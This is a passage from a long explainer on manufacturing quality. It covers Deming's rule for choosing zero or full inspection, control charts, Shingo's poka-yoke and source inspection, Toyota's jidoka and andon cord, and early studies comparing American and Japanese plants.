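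The rule also assumes that the cost of each failure doesn't depend on how many others there are. Suppose 1,000 brackets arrive each day, 8 of them bad, and the repair bench can fix five machines a day at $50 each. Any further failures hold up the line, at $500 each. The defect rate is below 1 percent, so under the simple rule the company would not inspect, and the failures would cost $1,750 a day. Inspecting every bracket would cost $500. If exactly 8 were bad every day, the cheapest plan would be to inspect 375 brackets, find three of the bad ones and leave five for the bench, at a total cost of $437.50. In practice the number would vary, and the company would inspect many more than 375, but not all 1,000.

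Deming's formula also counts only the benefit of a check for the bracket being checked. That is right if bad brackets occur independently. But if a drill bit breaks and spoils every bracket after it, finding one bad bracket warns the plant about the others, and a few checks can protect hundreds of parts. A plant can check the first and last brackets of a run and, if both are good, reasonably conclude that those in between are too. Michel Baudin points out in his blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) that this works only if the plant knows the order in which it made the parts, which a buyer opening a crate usually doesn't.

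Sampling adds little information when defects are very rare. Baudin's example is a supplier that has delivered 3 bad parts in a million. A new lot of 1,000 has a 99.6 percent chance of containing no bad parts. Testing 260 of them without finding a bad one raises this to 99.7 percent, and testing 760 raises it to 99.9 percent. He would accept such lots untested. If a single bad part turned up, he would treat it as evidence that something had changed at the supplier and inspect every part until the supplier had fixed the problem.

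### What does a bad part cost?

Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a bad part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Deming conceded that the repair bill is only a small part of the loss once a product has reached a customer, and that nobody can estimate the business lost from that customer and from the people who hear the complaints.

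Assuming that a final test finds every bad part hides much of this cost. MCADCafe's *The Importance of Test* works through an invented company that buys 100,000 custom chips for about $1 million. Each bad chip that gets onto a circuit board costs $200 to repair. If 5 percent of the chips are bad, the repairs cost as much as the chips did. If 0.1 percent are bad, they cost $20,000. But one in ten boards with a bad chip passes the board test, and the fault ends up in a $5,000 computer. If the company then had to replace the whole computer, the average cost of a bad chip would be $680, and the break-even defect rate would be less than a third of the rate calculated from repair costs alone.

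When k2 is uncertain, a company can use the rule to find its break-even value. If gauging costs $0.50 per bracket and 0.2 percent of brackets are bad, inspection pays when a bad bracket costs more than $250. A manager who can't say what an angry customer costs may still know whether it is more than $250.

The defect rate can also be hard to estimate. Deming calculated that at a rate of 1 in 5,000, inspectors would have to examine 80,000 parts to find about 16 bad ones, and the estimate would still have a standard error of 25 percent. By then the process might have changed. For rates that low, he recommended control charts of measurements, such as the diameter of a hole, because a drift in the measurements shows up long before anyone finds a bad part.

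The rule also works less well for products with many parts. If a radio has 300 parts and each has a one in a thousand chance of being bad, about a quarter of the radios will fail. At $0.50 a check and $50 a repair, testing every part would cost $150 a radio, while repairing the failures would cost about $15 a radio on average. Neither testing every part nor accepting the failures is a good solution. Deming concluded that manufacturers of complicated products can afford to fully inspect only a few parts, and that the rest must arrive with almost no defects.

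### Factories that never stopped inspecting

Papadakis compared the rule with factory practice in *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (1985). In the cases he analysed, the plants acted as the rule recommended, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. He chose the cases, so they show that the rule can work, but they don't show how often factories follow it.

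Deming meant for a plant to inspect everything only while it improved the process, and to stop once the defect rate fell below break-even. In several of Papadakis's cases the rate didn't fall that far over a long period, and he judged that 100 percent inspection would remain necessary indefinitely.

A buyer might get stuck with inspection partly because the early improvements in quality save it little. If inspectors catch every bad bracket, the buyer pays $0.50 per bracket whether 3 percent or 1.5 percent are bad, so halving the defect rate saves it little beyond the trouble of finding spares. If inspectors catch 80 percent, halving the rate cuts the cost only from $0.80 to $0.65. The large saving comes when the rate is low enough to stop inspecting. At 0.2 percent, the cost is $0.10. A manager who judges each improvement by next month's savings could give up long before then. The supplier,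 by contrast, pays for the bad brackets, so it gains from every one it doesn't make.

By the same figures, cutting the defect rate from 3 percent with fallible inspectors to 0.2 percent with no inspectors saves $0.70 per bracket, or $7,000 per 10,000 brackets. If a better jig costs less than it saves over its life, the company should buy it, but the break-even calculation doesn't include that option.

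### Defects that nobody knows how to prevent

Sometimes a company can't improve its process enough to stop inspecting. Baudin notes that Deming made an exception for work in which mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable", and that his examples were integrated circuits and the calculations and other paperwork in a bank. In terms of the rule, "inevitable" means that p won't come down and "intolerable" means that k2 is very large, so full inspection stays cheaper than none. Baudin adds the older example of lead shot. Manufacturers make it by pouring molten lead through a sieve, and they can't make every drop round, so they roll the solidified drops down chutes, keep the ones that roll well and melt the others again.

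Deming's exception for circuits fits with his advice to the television manufacturer to stop testing them. The circuit maker has to sort them because some will always fail. The buyer doesn't have to sort them again if nearly all the circuits it receives are good.

Chip makers do this sorting with automatic test equipment, and better, cheaper testing makes 100 percent inspection the right choice more often. Suppose a machine could check a bracket for $0.05 instead of $0.50 and catch 99 percent of the bad ones. The break-even rate would drop from 1.25 percent to about 0.1 percent, so it would pay to check every bracket even when only 0.2 percent were bad. Baudin notes that a test machine's throughput also depends on the order in which it runs the tests.

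Some of the exceptions are now narrower. Baudin notes that people now expect a bank to pay a utility bill correctly without a human check, but would still expect someone to look at an occasional $300,000 transfer from Russia to the United States. Some products can't be fully inspected because the test destroys them, as when a fuse is tested by blowing it. For these, Deming saw no solution except to get the process under control and make the products properly in the first place.

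Even where the rule favours no inspection, Deming wanted a company to keep examining some incoming material, perhaps skipping some lots, and to compare the results with the supplier's own records. SPC for Excel also cautions that a buyer who never looks can't know whether the supplier's process is still in control. According to Baudin, the big car and car-parts companies kept their inspections in the 1980s but began using them mainly to control the process and learn about it, and less to filter out bad units, and aerospace later did the same.

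Inspection can catch bad parts and track a supplier's quality at the same time. One company that consulted Deming was buying metal rods, about 1 percent of which were bad. Checking a rod cost 7 cents, and each bad one that got through cost $15. Deming told the company to inspect every rod, plot the share of bad rods in each lot on a chart, send copies to the supplier, perhaps monthly, and ask for the supplier's charts in return.

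## How can defects be prevented or caught where they arise?

The chart that Deming asked the rod buyer to keep would have been more useful to the rod maker, who could act on it while the machine was still running. Engineers call using charts this way *statistical process control*, and Deming taught it for most of his career. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, admired the method for years but then decided that a factory could do better with cheap devices that check every item, ideally before a defect occurs.

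### How a control chart works

Suppose the bracket plant wants to monitor its drill. Every day a worker checks 200 brackets as they come off it and plots the share with misplaced holes on a graph. After a few weeks the plant calculates the average share, say 4 percent, and draws a horizontal line there. It then adds *control limits* above and below the line to show how far a day's share is likely to vary by chance while the drill stays the same.

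ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a sheet from an English health service trust, gives the upper limit as p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average share of defective items and n is the sample size. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the share usually varies between samples of that size. With an average of 4 percent and samples of 200 brackets, it is about 0.0139, so the upper limit is 0.04 + 0.0416, or about 8.2 percent. The lower limit is slightly below zero, so the plant sets it at zero.

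In a sample of 200, the upper limit of 8.2 percent is just over 16 bad brackets. A day with 14 (7 percent) is not a signal, although 14 is nearly twice the usual 8. A day with 17 (8.5 percent) is a signal that something has changed. Even if nothing has changed, the plant will see 14 or more about once in 32 working days, and 17 or more about once in 330. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, described the limits as a way to keep down the total loss from adjusting machines that should be left alone and failing to adjust machines that need it.

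With 200 brackets a day, the chart is slow to pick up a modest change. If the true share of misplaced holes rose to 6 percent, only about one day in ten would have 17 or more. If it doubled to 8 percent, a little over two days in five would. Deming (1969), in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan*, also counted runs and other patterns as signals, such as a long string of days above the average.

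He recalled in the same paper that Americans at first often confused process control with acceptance sampling. An inspector might pull the same 200 brackets for either purpose, but in process control he charts them to decide what to do about the drill rather than whether to accept the lot.

### Who has to act

A point outside the control limits indicates a special cause, such as a chipped bit, and Deming thought the worker at the machine could almost always find and correct it. The worker could usually plot the chart too, since it takes only simple arithmetic, but management had to start the charting and keep it going.

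When all the points fall inside the limits, the worker should leave the drill alone. The remaining variation comes from the system, through what the textbooks of the time, following Shewhart, called chance causes. Deming agreed that the worker should leave this variation alone, but managers should work to reduce it, because only they can buy better steel or replace the jig.

In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) plotted the results of 20 operators doing much the same job. All of them fell within the control limits, around an average of 2 percent defective, so he concluded that the 2 percent would continue until management changed something. In 1975 he described a small shoe manufacturer who blamed careless and inexperienced operators for having to rethread their sewing machines so often. Every operator on every machine had the same trouble, and a few tests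 traced it to the cheap thread the owner was buying. The lost machine time cost the owner hundreds of times what he had saved on thread.

Deming compared a worker in statistical control to a blindfolded person drawing handfuls from a mixture of black and white beans, where the black beans are defects. If a foreman complains about the black beans, the worker can only change how he draws, which doesn't reduce their number and may add to the variation. One plant made its workers repair, on their own time, every defective item they had made during the shift. In the model by Lu and colleagues, a rule like that makes workers more careful. Deming said the day-to-day rejection figures proved the plant wrong, though he didn't print them.

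A steady control chart doesn't prove that people are being careful. Deming accepted that a process can be in control amid "mild but uniform carelessness", and he considered that carelessness part of the system. He held management responsible for teaching workers what mistakes cost, and thought that reprimanding one person for what everybody did would only cause resentment.

A signal does not prove that somebody is to blame. In one year, a trucking company's 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine. That is about four each, and Deming calculated an upper limit of 12. Seven drivers reached it, and they made 18 percent of the mistakes. He advised the managers to find out whether these seven had unusually difficult routes or high mileage before criticising them, and it turned out that they had. Until then, the company had sent the same warning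 letter for every mistake, whether it was a driver's first or fifteenth that year.

### Shingo's three kinds of inspection

Shingo at first held the view of inspection that Deming attacked. In a chapter included in Robinson's anthology *Modern Approaches to Manufacturing Improvement* (1990), he recalled learning that inspection meant comparing goods with a standard, mainly to remove the bad ones. He thought this kind, *judgment inspection*, was the only one. He used samples when checking everything was too much trouble. He assumed that some defects were inevitable in human work and that stricter inspection would reduce them.

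Shingo called sorting good items from bad *judgment inspection*, and mass inspection at the end of the line is an example. He came to distinguish it from two kinds of inspection that can reduce the number of defects a factory makes. In *informative inspection*, someone finds a defect and reports it to the people running the process, so that they can stop making more. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* (2017), a summary of his scheme, includes control charts in this category. In *source inspection*, a worker or device checks for the conditions that cause a defect before the defect occurs.

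Preventing defects depends on distinguishing them from errors. If a driller loads a bracket blank backwards, he has made an error, but there is no defect until he drills it. ChampionX's *Improving Quality*, an account of one manufacturer's methods, quotes Shingo as saying that "we absolutely cannot prevent" errors, but that a factory can keep them from becoming defects. Checking the blank's position before drilling is source inspection, because it catches the error before it causes a defect. Gauging the finished hole is too late for that bracket, though it may help prevent a defect in the next one.

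Feedback about a defect is most useful when it arrives quickly, so Shingo wanted the people doing the work to inspect it. In a *successive check*, each worker examines the previous worker's work before adding to it. The painter would gauge the hole before painting the bracket, and could tell the driller about a bad one within minutes if no pile of brackets was waiting between them. In a *self-check*, the driller gauges his own holes. Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, explain that self-checks give feedback even faster, and that a worker who has just made a bad part may remember what was different about it. They recommend self-checks where possible and successive checks otherwise.

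A successive check traces each bad bracket to the worker who drilled it, though it might seem to invite the reliance on others that Deming saw in pairs of inspectors. Deming suggested something close to successive checks in 1971. He called quality assurance between operations vital and said that a plant might, with caution, pay operators for correcting defects passed on to them and charge the operator who caused them.

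### Poka-yoke

Shingo relied on the poka-yoke (pronounced POH-kah YOH-kay) to make checks on every item quick and cheap. A poka-yoke is a device or design that makes a particular mistake impossible or immediately obvious. Shingo coined the word, which means mistake-proofing, after an operator took offence in 1963 at the term Japanese factories already used, baka-yoke, or foolproofing.

One of his early devices was a small dish. Workers assembling a part with two push buttons, each with a spring underneath, sometimes left a spring out. Under the new method, the worker first counted two springs into the dish. If one was still there at the end, the worker could put it in immediately. The dish reveals a forgotten spring before the part moves on, though it doesn't stop anyone from forgetting one. It works only if the worker counts correctly, since a worker who takes one spring and fits one spring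 will also finish with an empty dish.

General Motors had a machine that welded nuts to sheet metal panels, feeding the nuts in from below, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feed jammed, the machine ran anyway and produced a panel with no nut. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car was welded together and a worker had nowhere to put a bolt. To prevent this, engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that held the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire could touch only the nut. Current flowed only when a nut was in place, and without current the machine stayed idle.

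Many such devices are cheap. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control* describes 112 examples, and according to its publisher most cost less than $100 to put in place. *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, a book from the American government health agency AHRQ, adds that the cost is often a one-off, apart from a little calibration and maintenance. A low one-off cost reduces the break-even defect rate, which was 1 percent for gauging brackets at $0.50 each. A $100 device that checks 100,000 brackets costs a tenth of a cent per bracket. If it catches every case of the error, and a bad bracket still costs $50 to repair, it saves money when more than one bracket in 50,000 has that error.

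However, each poka-yoke device deals with only the mistakes its designer thought of. A pin on the drill table that blocks a blank loaded backwards does nothing about a worn jig. Some measures called poka-yoke also prevent very little. John Dyer, a host of IndustryWeek's podcast episode *Quality Words from Dr. Deming* (2025), ranks signs as the lowest of three levels of poka-yoke, below partial barriers and processes redesigned so that nobody can make a bad part. He treats only the redesign as a full solution.

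### Where Deming and Shingo disagreed

Shingo wrote that when he first heard of statistics, in 1951, he thought it was the best technique there was, and that he needed 26 years to be "completely free of its spell". He had three complaints about control charts. Workers plot only samples, so some defects get through between samples. The charts are designed to hold defects at their current level, when the aim should be to eliminate them. And in practice, he said, news of a problem reaches the process too slowly.

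The complaint about sampling is sound. If a chipped bit starts to ruin every hole just after the driller has taken his sample, the chart won't show the problem until the next sample, whereas checking every bracket would find it at once. The complaint about holding defects steady applies more to the textbooks than to Deming, who thought that bringing a process under control only made it ready for its most important improvements. On the complaint about speed, Grout and Downs agree that information about defects arrives sooner when workers check everything, but they doubt that anyone will necessarily act on it sooner. That depends on managers and workers, and Shingo himself wrote that defects will never fall if workers don't change their methods when defects occur.

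Deming took samples to guide improvement, not to pick out bad products, according to Hunter's reply to Mark Graban's *Re-Discovering W. Edwards Deming* (2006). Graban, who runs Lean Blog, had described the disagreement as Deming's sampling against Toyota's 100 percent inspection, as people often do, and he accepted the correction.

Deming and Shingo differed more over what causes defects. Shingo traced them to workers' errors, and Deming mostly to the system. Grout and Downs suspect that the two men would have argued about this at length, and they decline to settle the question. But Shingo asked factories to change the equipment so that a lapse of attention did no harm, rather than asking workers to be more careful. In Deming's terms, that is a change to the system, and managers have to approve and pay for it.

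Shingo and Deming disagreed more firmly about zero defects. Shingo thought a factory could achieve it. Deming called "zero defects" a "theatrical catchword" and thought a bad item would inevitably get out now and then, however careful the manufacturer. He also had reservations about automatic controls that hold a dimension within bounds, which he said could waste material and machine time without improving the system.

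Which method works better depends partly on the kind of defect. A yes-or-no check on every part catches a forgotten spring. But if a drill is slowly drifting off centre, every bracket will pass a yes-or-no gauge until one fails, while a chart of the measured distances could show the drift days earlier. Grout and Downs conclude that charts are more effective against variation in measurements than Shingo's checks, and that source inspection is good at eliminating mistakes and keeping special causes from coming back.

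Baudin, in *When to Use Statistics, One-Piece Flow, or Mistake-Proofing to Improve Quality*, adds that the choice of method depends on the share of defective parts, and he uses rough figures from car-parts companies to relate the two.

| Defective parts | Main problem | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 3% | The process can't reliably meet the specification | Statistical methods and process engineering |
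| 3% to 1% | Workers find problems too late | Moving parts one at a time, in order |
| 1% to 0.0015% | Human error | Mistake-proofing |

The stages overlap, and a single machine can need more than one remedy. One of Baudin's examples is a furnace that treats 200 silicon wafers at a time, a load worth about $250,000. Engineers used statistically designed experiments to work to reduce variation in results from one end of the load to the other. About four times a year, an operator also entered the code for the wrong program and ruined a whole load. A $50,000 controller stopped this, and the first load it saved would have paid for it five times over.

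The problem in his other example was solved without statistics. Workers had to put a pound of oil into each 20-pound car part in a batch on a cart. The dispenser measured the oil accurately, but a distracted worker could skip a part or fill it twice, and nobody can feel the difference between 20 pounds and 21. The remedy was to pass the parts one at a time in front of a fixed dispenser, and then to add an automatic scale that stopped unfilled parts from leaving.

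Baudin reports that plants which move parts one at a time don't allow sampling between steps. Bad parts would pile up between samples, and measuring every fifth part would interrupt the routine workers repeat for every part. Instead, these plants check every part with a quick pass-or-fail gauge or, where that is enough, check only the first and last pieces of a run. These checks suit a process that already works well and fails only occasionally. The bracket plant, with 4 percent of its holes misplaced by a worn jig, would do better to begin with the chart and a new jig.

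## How do jidoka and the authority to stop the line work?

With checks at every station, a factory finds defects sooner, but a faulty machine keeps making them until somebody stops it. Under Toyota's principle of *jidoka*, a machine stops by itself when something is abnormal, and a worker who notices a problem can also stop production. Toyota loosely translates the word as "automation with a human touch".

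### Sakichi Toyoda's loom

The principle is older than Toyota's car business. Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded that business, built Japan's first power loom in the 1890s. A loom passes a crosswise thread, the *weft*, through many lengthwise threads, the *warp*. If a thread snaps and the loom keeps running, it weaves flawed cloth. Toyoda's loom stopped when the weft broke or ran out. His firm's 1905 model also stopped when a warp thread broke, and it held the warp at a constant tension so that fewer threads broke, according to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*.

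On the Type G loom of 1924, a small piece of sheet metal hung from every warp thread, held up by the thread's tension, according to AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)*. When a thread broke, its piece of metal dropped and the loom stopped. Until then, many workers had done little except watch for broken threads.

Suppose that each loom breaks a thread every 30 minutes and that mending it takes two minutes. A weaver who has to watch for breaks can safely tend only one loom, and she spends 28 minutes of every 30 watching. If the looms stop by themselves when a thread breaks, she can tend four and spend eight minutes of every 30 mending. The Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *Toyoda Power Loom* reports that one person ran three or four of the early looms and that productivity rose by up to 20 times. Three or four looms per person can't account for a twentyfold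 gain, so most of it presumably came from replacing hand weaving with steam power.

Sources date the self-stopping loom to 1896, 1897 or 1902. Toyota's *Expansion into Nagoya* says that Sakichi Toyoda finished a prototype in 1896, and that his brother bought and repaired a second-hand steam engine to drive it, but Toyota counts the loom as complete in 1897. The 1902 date comes from a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, of a later edition of Toyota's booklet on its production system. But the chronology in Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *Sakichi Toyoda* lists only the founding of a firm for 1902, so 1896 is the best date for the first working version.

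### What happens when a worker calls for help

A loom can detect a broken thread, but on a car assembly line people do much of the work and have to notice problems themselves. They report them through the *andon*, a signal named after the Japanese word for a paper lantern. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* quotes Takehiko Harada, who wrote a book on the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno, as saying the first one was on an engine machining line, probably in the 1950s. A worker who expected to fall behind pressed a button to light a yellow lamp. If the team hadn't caught up by a set point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped.

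Ford had a similar system before Toyota. A 1931 book by Edwin Norwood described an overhead cord at Ford's River Rouge complex that any worker could pull, and Ford expected them to use it. The cord stopped the conveyor and lit a lamp in a control room, which sent a mechanic if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota executives visited River Rouge in 1950, but nobody has shown that they copied the cord. Unlike Ford's cord, a Toyota worker's signal brought help before it stopped the line.

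*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report from Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, describes how Laura Wilshire, an assembly worker, found that a seatbelt fitting on a Camry had not screwed in properly. She pulled the cord, five colleagues gathered round, and they soon found the cause and fixed the problem.

Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* quotes the usual sequence from the booklet, which Toyota wrote for outsiders. The worker pulls a rope or pushes a button, and a numbered lamp on a large board shows which station needs help. A supervisor hurries over. In present-day plants this is usually a *team leader*, an experienced worker who looks after a small group. The line keeps moving towards the next *fixed position*, the point at which every worker has completed one job. If the worker and team leader solve the problem before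 the line reaches that point, it doesn't stop.

If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position, which keeps the stations in step. Martin adds that interrupting people in the middle of a job tends to cause mistakes, so an immediate stop could create new defects at stations that had no problem.

Then someone has to find out why the problem arose. Toyota's trainers teach people to ask "why?" repeatedly until they reach a cause they can remove. Suppose a seatbelt bolt won't go in because there is paint in the threaded hole. The paint got in because the plug that should cover the hole was missing, and the plug was missing because the paint shop had run out. Cleaning the hole fixes only that car, while a bin that shows the paint shop when plugs are running low is a *countermeasure*, because it keeps the problem from coming back. Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) reports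 that a team leader who hasn't found a solution within a set period, usually five days, passes the problem up to a group leader.

Toyota's own accounts differ on whether a pull stops the line. Toyota Europe's booklet *Toyota Production System* describes pulling the andon as "literally stopping the production line". Toyota UK's *Andon* described an automatic halt too, but when a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant called the andon an alert, the company replied that "essentially both are correct". That is fair if the line stops only when nobody solves the problem first. John Shook, who worked for Toyota in the 1980s, writes that the line halts only after the team leader has decided to let it. A slow or unwilling leader matters more under Shook's description, because in the booklet's sequence an unanswered call stops the line by itself.

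Most calls can't stop the line, or the plant would build hardly any cars. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* takes its figures from the Kentucky plant's virtual tour, which gives 5,000 pulls and 2,000 vehicles a day, with a new vehicle due every 55 seconds. At that pace 2,000 vehicles take about 30 hours of running time, so the plant must have more than one line. Workers pull a cord once for every 22 seconds that a line runs. If one pull in ten stopped a line for a minute, the stops would total more than eight hours a day, compared with 50 minutes if one in a hundred did. Mark Graban of Lean Blog saw frequent calls and a single stop when he watched Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan in 2012.

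### What does a stop cost?

Suppose a line makes one car a minute and somebody sets a tightening tool wrongly. The mistake spoils one car if the worker notices it on the first, but up to 240 if nobody notices until the cars reach final inspection four hours later. The number of spoiled cars is the speed of the line multiplied by the time until someone notices.

Say the line employs 300 people, and repairing a car after final inspection takes an hour because other parts are in the way. Repairing 240 cars takes 240 hours of labour. If the worker calls at once and the line stops for five minutes while someone resets the tool, the plant makes five fewer cars and wastes 25 hours of labour while 300 people stand idle. The stop would have to last 48 minutes to waste as much labour as the repairs.

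But most of that saving comes from noticing the fault early rather than from stopping the line. Once the worker has reported the tool, the plant could let the line run during the five minutes, mark the five bad cars and repair them later. That would take five hours of labour, compared with the 25 lost by stopping. On these figures, stopping is better only if each repair would take more than five hours.

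Toyota reduces the labour lost to a stop by keeping small stocks of part-built cars, called buffers, between sections of the line. If a section of 30 people stops for five minutes while the other sections work from the buffers, the stop wastes two and a half hours of labour, half as much as the five repairs.

A stop can also save enough time later to make up for the time it loses. If the same tool goes wrong every week and the plant always keeps the line running, repairs take five hours a week indefinitely. Stopping the whole line loses 20 hours more than keeping it running, but if the stop leads a manager to fix the tool for good, the plant recovers those hours in four weeks. If the manager does nothing, the plant has only lost more production.

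Toyota's managers do weigh these costs, according to Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?*. Graban's guide at Takaoka, Brad Schmidt of the consultancy Kaizen Institute, told him that in a bad case they might choose to lose $1 million by stopping now rather than $10 million later. A faulty wiring harness deep inside the car is a much better reason to stop than a faulty steering wheel, because workers can replace the wheel at the end of the line but can't easily reach the harness.

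None of this helps with a fault that nobody on the line can see. A worker has no reason to signal a problem with an accelerator pedal that moves freely when it is fitted. In 2010, after reports of sticking pedals in cars that customers were already driving, Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, halted production of eight models at five North American plants. In a newspaper article quoted in The Systems Thinker, he wrote that he had "pulled the andon cord for our company".

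### Who has to act?

In a factory that relies on final inspection, the people who first see a defect can leave it for someone else. Toyota requires the worker who finds a problem to report it and the team leader to respond.

*How to Change a Culture* (Shook, 2010) describes how this worked at NUMMI, a plant in Fremont, California, that Toyota and General Motors ran together from the 1980s. Some GM managers questioned whether workers with a reputation for strikes and sabotage should have the right to stop the line. Toyota answered, "No, we intend to give them the obligation to stop it". In return, management promised a couple of thousand people that a team leader would come to help them within the job cycle, which was about a minute.

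Shook contrasts this with what he saw in 1995 at another American carmaker's plant near Detroit. An automated process had broken down, and a worker using a makeshift method put the wrong part on a car. The worker noticed the mistake almost immediately, but the car had already left his station. There was no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. He could have walked about 30 paces to a red button that shut down the whole line, and a supervisor would have come, though probably not to help. He did nothing, and only he and Shook ever knew about the mistake.

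The numbered lamp lets a plant trace each problem to a station, which should make workers more careful. But it also shows everyone on the line who is having trouble, which gives workers a reason not to pull the cord.

Toyota tried to remove that reason by focusing on the cause of a problem rather than the person. NUMMI supervisors who had trained in Japan said they most wanted to take home the ability to solve problems without looking for someone to blame. They said they were used to asking "five whos", while Toyota asked "five whys". By Shook's account, the trainers did call out people who kept repeating the same mistake, "loud and clear". Deming would first have asked whether those people were making more mistakes than the system alone would produce.

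The arrangement also shows managers problems they would rather not hear about. Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota manager at NUMMI, had six young GM managers who always told him "No problem!" when he asked how things were going. He finally exploded, "No problem is problem! Managers' job is to see problems!"

Keeping the promise of help takes a lot of staff. Graban counted roughly one team leader for every eight workers at Takaoka, so about a ninth of each team had no fixed assembly job. Harada warned against giving team leaders routine production work when no lamp is lit. A leader in the middle of a one-minute job when the lamp comes on may not be free until the car has reached the fixed position. When nobody is calling, Harada wanted leaders to look into earlier calls and keep the same problems from recurring.

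### Why do copies fail?

Other manufacturers copied the cord easily, but their workers often didn't pull it. Schifferes reported that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice. He blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Lean Blog has repeated the comparison since 2007, and it is now common in writing about Toyota's methods.

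The figures come from that BBC report, which doesn't say where Schifferes got them or how many vehicles the Dearborn plant was building. He also described a pull as stopping the line, though most pulls at Toyota don't. Toyota's virtual tour of the same plant gives 5,000 pulls a day, or 25,000 in a five-day week, which is hard to reconcile with his 2,000 a week, so the exact ratio of a thousand to one means little. Still, if two pulls a week is even roughly right, Ford's workers were hardly using the cord. According to Miller, Ohno used to say that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. A new truck plant very probably had more than two problems a week worth reporting.

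Ford prepared for the cord. Jeffrey Liker, co-author of *Toyota Culture*, told Graban that the company worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and created team leaders who were free to answer calls. Ford's finance staff then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, which made the same trucks without team leaders, and said they would eliminate the role if it didn't prove its worth. In Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*, Liker also points to an old system that let workers claim jobs by seniority. He thinks mistrust was a real cause, but not the whole explanation.

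Toyota's 1992 booklet would not have warned Ford about most of this. It covers the rope, the lamp and the fixed position in detail, but according to Graban's Lean Blog post *What Toyota Said About Their Own Production System in 1992* (2026), it leaves out how a supervisor should treat the person who pulled the rope. Graban doubts that Toyota was hiding anything and thinks it took the supervisor's response for granted after decades of training managers on the factory floor.

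He also thinks workers who don't pull the cord are behaving rationally. A worker who pulls it lights a lamp with his station's number on it and brings a supervisor over, perhaps for nothing. If he lets the problem go, someone else will have to deal with it later, and probably nobody will connect it with him. Graban thinks that whether a worker pulls the cord next time depends on how the supervisor reacts, particularly to a false alarm. A supervisor whose bosses judge him by the number of cars he gets out has a reason to resent every call.

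Japanese workers don't find it easier. Schmidt told Graban that people in Japan value harmony, which makes them reluctant to point out problems, and that the andon was partly a way around this. Toyota admits in its booklet that its methods create "a creative tension in the workplace", and that "Employees don't coast." Union critics call these methods "management by stress". If they are right, some calls for help mean that the pace is too fast, and management could use the same calls to find out how much more work each person can take.

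Workers also stop calling when nothing changes. Graban, in *Psychological Safety*, distinguishes this "futility factor" from fear, since the workers think speaking up is safe but not worth the effort. Toyota responded by acting on what workers told it. According to the 1992 booklet, employees in Japan proposed nearly two million improvements in 1990 and put 97 percent of them into practice, though these are the company's own figures.

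### Driving out fear

The Institute for Manufacturing gives Deming's eighth point as "Drive out fear, so that everyone may work effectively for the company". *Out of the Crisis by Edwards Deming* (2019), a reader's notes on the book, gives his reason, that nobody can do his best work "unless he feels secure". Driving out fear becomes more urgent when inspectors are removed. An inspector may find a misplaced hole that a driller is afraid to report, but a plant that depends on its workers to report defects has no second check.

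Deming also wrote in *Out of the Crisis*, as quoted by the Deming Institute, that managing by numerical goals "is usually management by fear". Ford's finance staff gave Dearborn something close to a numerical goal. Team leaders who had to prove their worth against another plant's output had little reason to welcome calls that might stop the line.

Some of the fear is about losing one's job, and kind words from a supervisor can't remove that. At Toyota, the immediate boss who answered a worker's call had no power to hire or fire him. NUMMI's managers departed from this slightly by letting production supervisors take part in hiring interviews. Toyota's personnel managers in Japan objected because they thought this would teach new workers that their jobs depended on their boss.

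NUMMI protected jobs when sales fell in the late 1980s and it had several hundred more workers than it needed. Its contract committed it to taking other steps before laying anyone off, including shortening operating hours and cutting managers' bonuses.

A company with a long record of layoffs can't get the same trust by announcing a new policy. In a 2012 blog commentary on Deming's eighth point, Baudin wrote that a company whose behaviour has built up fear over decades has to change its personnel policies, explain them and then keep to them. Dearborn's team leaders were under threat almost from the start. Liker believes Ford's approach would have worked with enough time and the right conditions, but he says he can't prove it.

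## What do factory results show?

Liker couldn't prove his point about Dearborn because one plant's history can't show what would have happened under different managers. Researchers got better evidence by comparing many plants that made the same product. In the early 1980s they compared American and Japanese makers of air conditioners and memory chips, and later in the decade they surveyed car plants around the world. The Japanese plants usually had fewer defects, but they differed from the others in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to inspection.

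### Room air conditioners

David Garvin of Harvard Business School chose to study room air conditioners because American and Japanese companies both made them, on assembly lines with similar layouts. In 1981 and 1982 he visited almost all the American plants and travelled to Japan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market*. Flower (1990), who interviewed Garvin for a health-care journal, adds that he gave out hundreds of questionnaires and questioned everyone from line supervisors to chief executives.

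The median American maker had 63.5 assembly-line defects per 100 units, while the median Japanese maker had less than one. A unit can have several defects, so if they fell on units at random, about 47 percent of the American units would have had at least one. American units also needed almost 17 times as many service calls as Japanese ones in the first year of warranty.

A plant can still repair the defects it finds on the line, whereas service calls come from customers. The American defect rate on the line was more than 60 times the Japanese rate, while the American service call rate was about 17 times the Japanese rate. The gap may have been smaller for service calls because American plants repaired many defects before shipping, or because many defects were too minor for a customer to call about. Either way, American customers still had far more trouble than Japanese customers, even after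 inspection and repair.

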